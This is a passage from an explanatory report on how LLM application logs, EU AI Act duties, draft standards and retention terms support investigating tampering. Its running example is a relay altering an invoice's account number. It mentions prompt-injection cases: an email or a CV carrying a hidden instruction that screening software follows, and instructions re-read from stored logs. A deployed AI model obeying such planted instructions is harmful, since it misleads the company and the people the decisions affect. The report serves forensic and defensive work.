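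A provider can avoid this variation if it accepts slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35% with its method, compared with 61.5% for the original method from Thinking Machines Lab. A provider that had saved the model, settings and seed could then reproduce an old answer exactly. It could also use a check like DiFR, which tests the recorded response against the model instead of generating a new one.

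An ordinary customer cannot tell from a single rerun whether the original exchange was tampered with. The answer can change without any tampering, and a forged invoice, for example, would probably produce the same false number every time.

Repeated runs can still help test a suspected cause. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's first test, all 62 changes occurred where the two best tokens had almost equal scores. A model that copies an account number from a clear document usually scores each digit well above the alternatives, so the number should vary less than the wording around it. An investigator could run the recorded context 100 times with the suspicious email and 100 times without it. If the false number appeared in 90 answers with the email and in none without it, the test would show that the email can cause the error. The investigator would still need the original records to establish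 what happened on the day the clerk asked.

### How current logging compares

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover much of what a caller should record about a model call, including the requested model, the model named in the response, the temperature and seed, token counts, and the response's identifier. Agents can also record each tool call with its arguments and result.

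But applications that follow the conventions do not record the text of instructions, requests or responses by default, because it is often sensitive and takes up a lot of space. A developer has to turn on this recording, and the software may then shorten long messages. In the invoice case, the default log would show that the assistant called a model at 10:14 and used 900 tokens, but not which account number the model gave. The conventions' section on streamed fragments contained only the word "TODO". According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has since moved the conventions to their own repository, so some details may have changed.

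The conventions also specify that the response's model field should contain the exact name of the model the provider used. If a relay is involved, the caller cannot verify this name, because the caller's software can only copy the name it receives, which the relay can falsify.

Response identifiers have a similar weakness. The company can quote an identifier such as "chatcmpl-123" when it asks the provider about an exchange, but the identifier does not show the content and is useful only if the provider kept a matching record. A relay could also replace it with its own identifier, which the provider would not recognise.

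Not every product uses the common format. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the forum of the software company Vercel, points out that the company's AI toolkit logged messages under its own field names, so other monitoring tools could not read them without an adapter. An investigator who collects records from several companies may have to convert them to one format before comparing hashes.

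Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, propose a common format for tamper-resistant records. These drafts have no official standing, since anyone can submit one, and they expire after six months unless somebody renews them. One of them, by Sharif, requires a hash chain and makes signatures optional. For high-risk systems, it also requires a record before any action that moves money, because an entry written afterwards cannot show that somebody checked the payment first.

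Sharif's records may contain hashes of inputs and outputs but not their text, and the hashes are optional for most kinds of record. A company that wants to keep the text must store it in a separate system. With hashes alone, an investigator could establish that the text had changed but not what the change was.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording whole conversations. IETF slides presenting the draft describe the goal as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature alone cannot prove this, because a signed record can still be false. Matching records from independent parties would be much better evidence.

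| What an investigation needs | OpenTelemetry | Sharif's draft | Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and responses | Optional, off by default | Hashes only; any text goes in a separate system | Yes, or a hash with the text in another system |
| Sampling settings | Yes | No specific field | No specific field |
| Source of each segment in the context | Only the role of each message | No | Not specified |
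| Changes made by a relay | No specific field | No specific record type | No specific record type |
| Actions taken | Yes; arguments and results optional | Yes, with hashes of the arguments | Yes |
| Protection against later edits | Not covered | Hash chain; signatures optional | Attestation and transparency logs, both optional |

The two largest gaps in the records are the source labels and the relay's changes, and reconstructing the invoice example requires both. AEX's signed receipts could fill part of the second gap, but relays would have to adopt them. A company can already record its own side of the exchange by logging the exact request and response, labelling every document its application retrieves, and regularly sending the log's latest hash to an outside timestamping service. It could then recognise a forged invoice or a hidden instruction that came through its own systems, but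 it would still need the provider's records to prove that a relay had changed something.

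## Legal duties, retention and privacy of the records

The provider may have deleted its records of what it received and what the model wrote by the time the clerk's company asks for them. European law will require companies to keep logs for some AI systems, but probably not for an invoice assistant. For most other systems, how long the records last depends on the contract.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

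The European Union's AI Act applies its logging duties to high-risk systems. These include certain safety-related systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that looks up suppliers' bank details does not obviously fit either group. Software that screens job applications usually falls under Annex III, so David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction is a better case for examining these duties.

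The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The provider of the screening software is its vendor, which may not be the company that runs the language model. The employer that uses the software is the "deployer".

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
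| 19 | Vendor | Keeping the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

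Because of the words "under its control", the employer may have no logs to keep if the screening software runs on the vendor's servers. Articles 12 and 26 do not mention relays.

The duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit the logging requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

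Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the vendor sold one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A screening program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

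### What a compliant log could miss

For most high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* lists the purposes of the logs but not their required contents. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the vendor's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article does not mention any of the four texts an investigator would compare.

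Suppose the vendor logs each CV as the applicant uploaded it, along with the time, the model's name and the returned score. The vendor could argue that this log serves all three purposes. But if a relay changed the score on its way back from the model, the log would contain only the altered score. And if the software converted the CV to plain text before sending it, the log would not show exactly what the model read.

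Article 12 does set a minimum list for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a wanted person's face in camera footage. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. If somebody altered an image so that the system missed a wanted person, the list would not require the log to contain that image, because there would be no match.

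Some engineers interpret the article more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model with related information, partly so that the vendor can find inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For the screening software, a record of roles and oversight might show whether a recruiter had really reviewed a score, but it would not show whether the score had changed before the recruiter saw it.

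### What the new standards add

Standards bodies are writing more detailed rules. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European committee CEN, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the vendor verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Screening software that follows an instruction in a CV could pass that check, since it may still be the version on the market, doing its intended job of scoring applicants.

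The draft may require some companies to keep logs for longer than six months. If a possible harm is irreversible, they must keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it. "Harm" here means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. Denying an applicant a job through discrimination might count as harm, but a company's payment to the wrong supplier probably would not.

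ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists events that should trigger a log entry, including a user's request, its outcome, an unusual input and a potential attack. The first two are more useful for investigating tampering because software can log them without having to detect an attack, and a relay that changes one digit may go undetected. Even if every request and outcome is logged, the entries can show where a change happened only if they include the text, or a hash of it, from both ends of the path.

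*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, now gives the international standard a 2026 number on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists a final draft for the European adoption. CEN plans to publish its own standard on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties start. Vendors that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, but only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

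### How long model providers keep requests

In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API requests and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, then deleted them unless the law required otherwise. Approved customers could get zero data retention, which kept their content out of the logs OpenAI used to monitor abuse. Anthropic offered similar agreements. These terms change, and some features store files or conversations separately, so the clerk's company would need to check the contract and settings that applied when she asked her question.

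If the provider keeps its copy for 30 days and a supplier complains after three weeks, the company has about nine days left to request it. Under zero retention, the provider may have no copy. Without that copy, the company would know that it sent an invoice with the account number 20318846 and received an answer with 77150293, but not whether the relay changed the invoice, the model made a mistake, or the relay changed the answer.

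A zero-retention agreement with the model provider does not cover a relay, which may keep the full text of everything it forwards. If the company later suspects the relay of tampering with an exchange, the relay could hold the only surviving copy.

Signed responses would make early deletion less harmful to an investigation. The provider could sign hashes of the request it received and the response it produced, send the signature to the company, and delete the text. The company would then hold the evidence itself. It still could not recover the instructions that the provider had added to the context, so the provider would also need to sign a version number for those instructions and keep the corresponding text.

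### Reasons not to keep everything

The records that help an investigator would also be useful to a thief. The clerk's requests contain bank details, an HR department's contain health information, and a programmer's may contain unreleased code. Passwords end up in this traffic too, and Liu and colleagues' decoy relays exposed 99 credentials. A relay operator can copy secrets as they pass through, but someone who steals six months of logs gets all the secrets recorded in that time at once.

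An attack can also restart from old logs. If an email contained an instruction for the model, an exact log contains it too, and an assistant that later searches the logs could read the instruction and follow it.

The AI Act's logging duties don't override data protection law. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that its personal data rules still apply to information companies process under the Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company that wanted to keep every prompt for ten years in case of a dispute would need a separate justification.

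### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that could be evidence of this.

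In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero-retention agreements. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such agreements. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people outside the lawsuit, but a district judge left the order in place that June.

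OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September 2025, but the data it had already set aside remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

The case supports arguments both for and against keeping records. The publishers needed the logs to test their claims, and a company that suspected tampering would need logs too. But users who had pressed "delete" had no control over whether OpenAI kept their conversations. Removing names and email addresses gives limited protection if a person has described their job, town and illness in the conversation.

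### Shorter retention and separate custody

The simplest compromise is to keep the full text for a limited time and stop deleting it if a dispute begins. The table shows the effect for a company that makes 10,000 requests a day. The last column is about an assistant that saved a false note from a web page and repeated it eight months later.

| Text kept for | Requests in storage | Supplier complains after 3 weeks | Supplier complains after 2 months | False note from 8 months ago |
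|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70,000 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| 30 days | 300,000 | Available | Lost | Lost |
| 180 days | 1.8 million | Available | Available | Lost |
| 365 days | 3.65 million | Available | Available | Available |

A company could keep different records for different lengths of time. It should keep the exchange in which an agent saves a note for at least as long as it keeps the note. It could delete a question about office opening hours after a week.

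The company might encrypt the text, store it with one firm and leave the key with another, so that a thief would have to break into both to read it. It could also require two people to approve each use of the key, which would make it harder for an employee to browse colleagues' questions. A court could still order the company to obtain the key and decrypt the text. These measures also cannot supply a record that nobody made, such as one of the context inside the provider's system.

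### Keeping hashes instead of text

A provider could delete the text and keep only its hash. If the company later produced its own copy, the provider could check it against the hash without having stored any invoices. But a plain hash does not hide a short secret. A thief who steals the hash of a four-digit approval code can find the code in at most 10,000 guesses, which takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

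The random number that Guan recommends prevents this. The company adds a long random value, s, before hashing the message m:

```
plain hash:         H(m)       at most 10,000 guesses
with secret value:  H(s, m)    up to 10,000 × 2^256 guesses if s has 256 bits
```

The thief now also has to guess s, which is not feasible. This works only if the company stores s separately from the log. If s is in the same stolen database, the thief can put it into the calculation and again needs at most 10,000 guesses. Websites often store random values, called salts, beside their users' password hashes. Those salts stop a thief from using one prepared table against every account, but they would not protect a four-digit code.

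The company and the provider need to use the same s, or their hashes of the same request won't match. The company could generate a new s for each exchange and send it with the request. The provider would use it to calculate the hashes, then delete it along with the text. A relay that reads the request would also learn s, but it would already have seen the message that s protects.

In the invoice case, the company could use its saved s to check the provider's record. If the hashes did not match, the company could replace 20318846 in its copy with the fraudster's number, 77150293, and calculate the hash again. A match would show that this was the only change. If the relay had also added a sentence, the hashes would still differ, and the company would not know what the model had read.

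At the end of the retention period, the company can destroy s. If no other copy of s exists, nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the message. Until s is destroyed, the company can link the hash to the clerk's question, so it should not treat the log as anonymous.

### Redaction that leaves usable evidence

Redaction removes sensitive details from a record before storage or before an investigator receives it. Passwords are good candidates because investigators rarely need them. Account numbers are harder to redact, because a privacy filter that replaced every one with "[ACCOUNT]" would make a forged invoice look the same as the genuine one.

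The company could instead replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account would always get the same code, so an investigator could see that the invoice and the answer contained different account numbers without learning either one. Someone with the key could check whether a suspected number matches a code. The filter would have to run on a copy, because filtering the original might also remove the invisible characters that carried an attack.

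Any redaction changes the text and therefore its hash. To get around this, the company can hash each segment of the context separately, with its own random value, and then hash the results together:

```
h1 = H(s1, system prompt)
h2 = H(s2, clerk's question)
h3 = H(s3, invoice)
h4 = H(s4, email)
record = H(h1, h2, h3, h4)
```

The company sends `record` to an outside timestamping service when the exchange happens. If it later wants to show an investigator the invoice and the email but not the clerk's question, it supplies those two segments with s3 and s4, and only the hashes h1 and h2 for the rest. The investigator can recalculate `record` and confirm that the invoice and the email have not changed since the timestamp. Because s2 stays secret, the investigator cannot work out the question by testing likely sentences against h2.

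The company still chooses which segments to reveal, so it could withhold the one that contains its own mistake. The investigator would see that a segment was missing and, if the company had kept the text, could request it or ask a court to order its release.
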